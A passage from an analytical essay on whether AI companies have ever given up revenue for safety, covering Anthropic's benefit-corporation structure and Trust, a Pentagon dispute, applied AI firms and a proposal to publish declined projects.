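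Weiss's strongest practical objection is that unusual corporate structures discourage investors, and so could leave careful companies short of money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* likewise suggested that some investors might value Anthropic's shares less because it is a benefit corporation. Anthropic has still raised money, but Weiss expected a few elite start-ups to have enough bargaining power to do so. An ordinary start-up selling safety tools might lack that power.

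Neither the Pentagon dispute nor the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra has really tested these structures. In the court's account of the Pentagon negotiations, Amodei and other executives decided what to refuse, and the Trust does not appear. That fits Weiss's view that founders hold much of the real power in a start-up. The Trust would face a proper test if the founders wanted to release a profitable model that the directors it had appointed thought was too dangerous.

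### Applied firms and tool vendors

There seems to be no well-documented case of an applied AI firm or a tool vendor giving up comparable business for the sake of safety. Goodfire reportedly refused to sell itself to OpenAI, but it may have done so for commercial reasons. Pieces Technologies changed how it advertised its error rates, but only after the Texas attorney general investigated it.

Such companies may still turn work down. A consultancy that declines a dangerous project has little reason to announce it, and would probably offend the client if it did. The sums are also smaller than at frontier labs, and few clients can retaliate as publicly as the Pentagon. Frontier labs attract reporters, lawsuits and congressional letters, so their refusals are much more likely to become public.

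Faculty's original claim remains difficult to judge. Safety and profit always align in its essay, so the essay can't show what the company would do if they conflicted. A firm in that position could publish how many projects it had declined each year, their approximate value and its reasons, without naming the clients. Its customers could then see whether it had ever given up money for safety, and how much.
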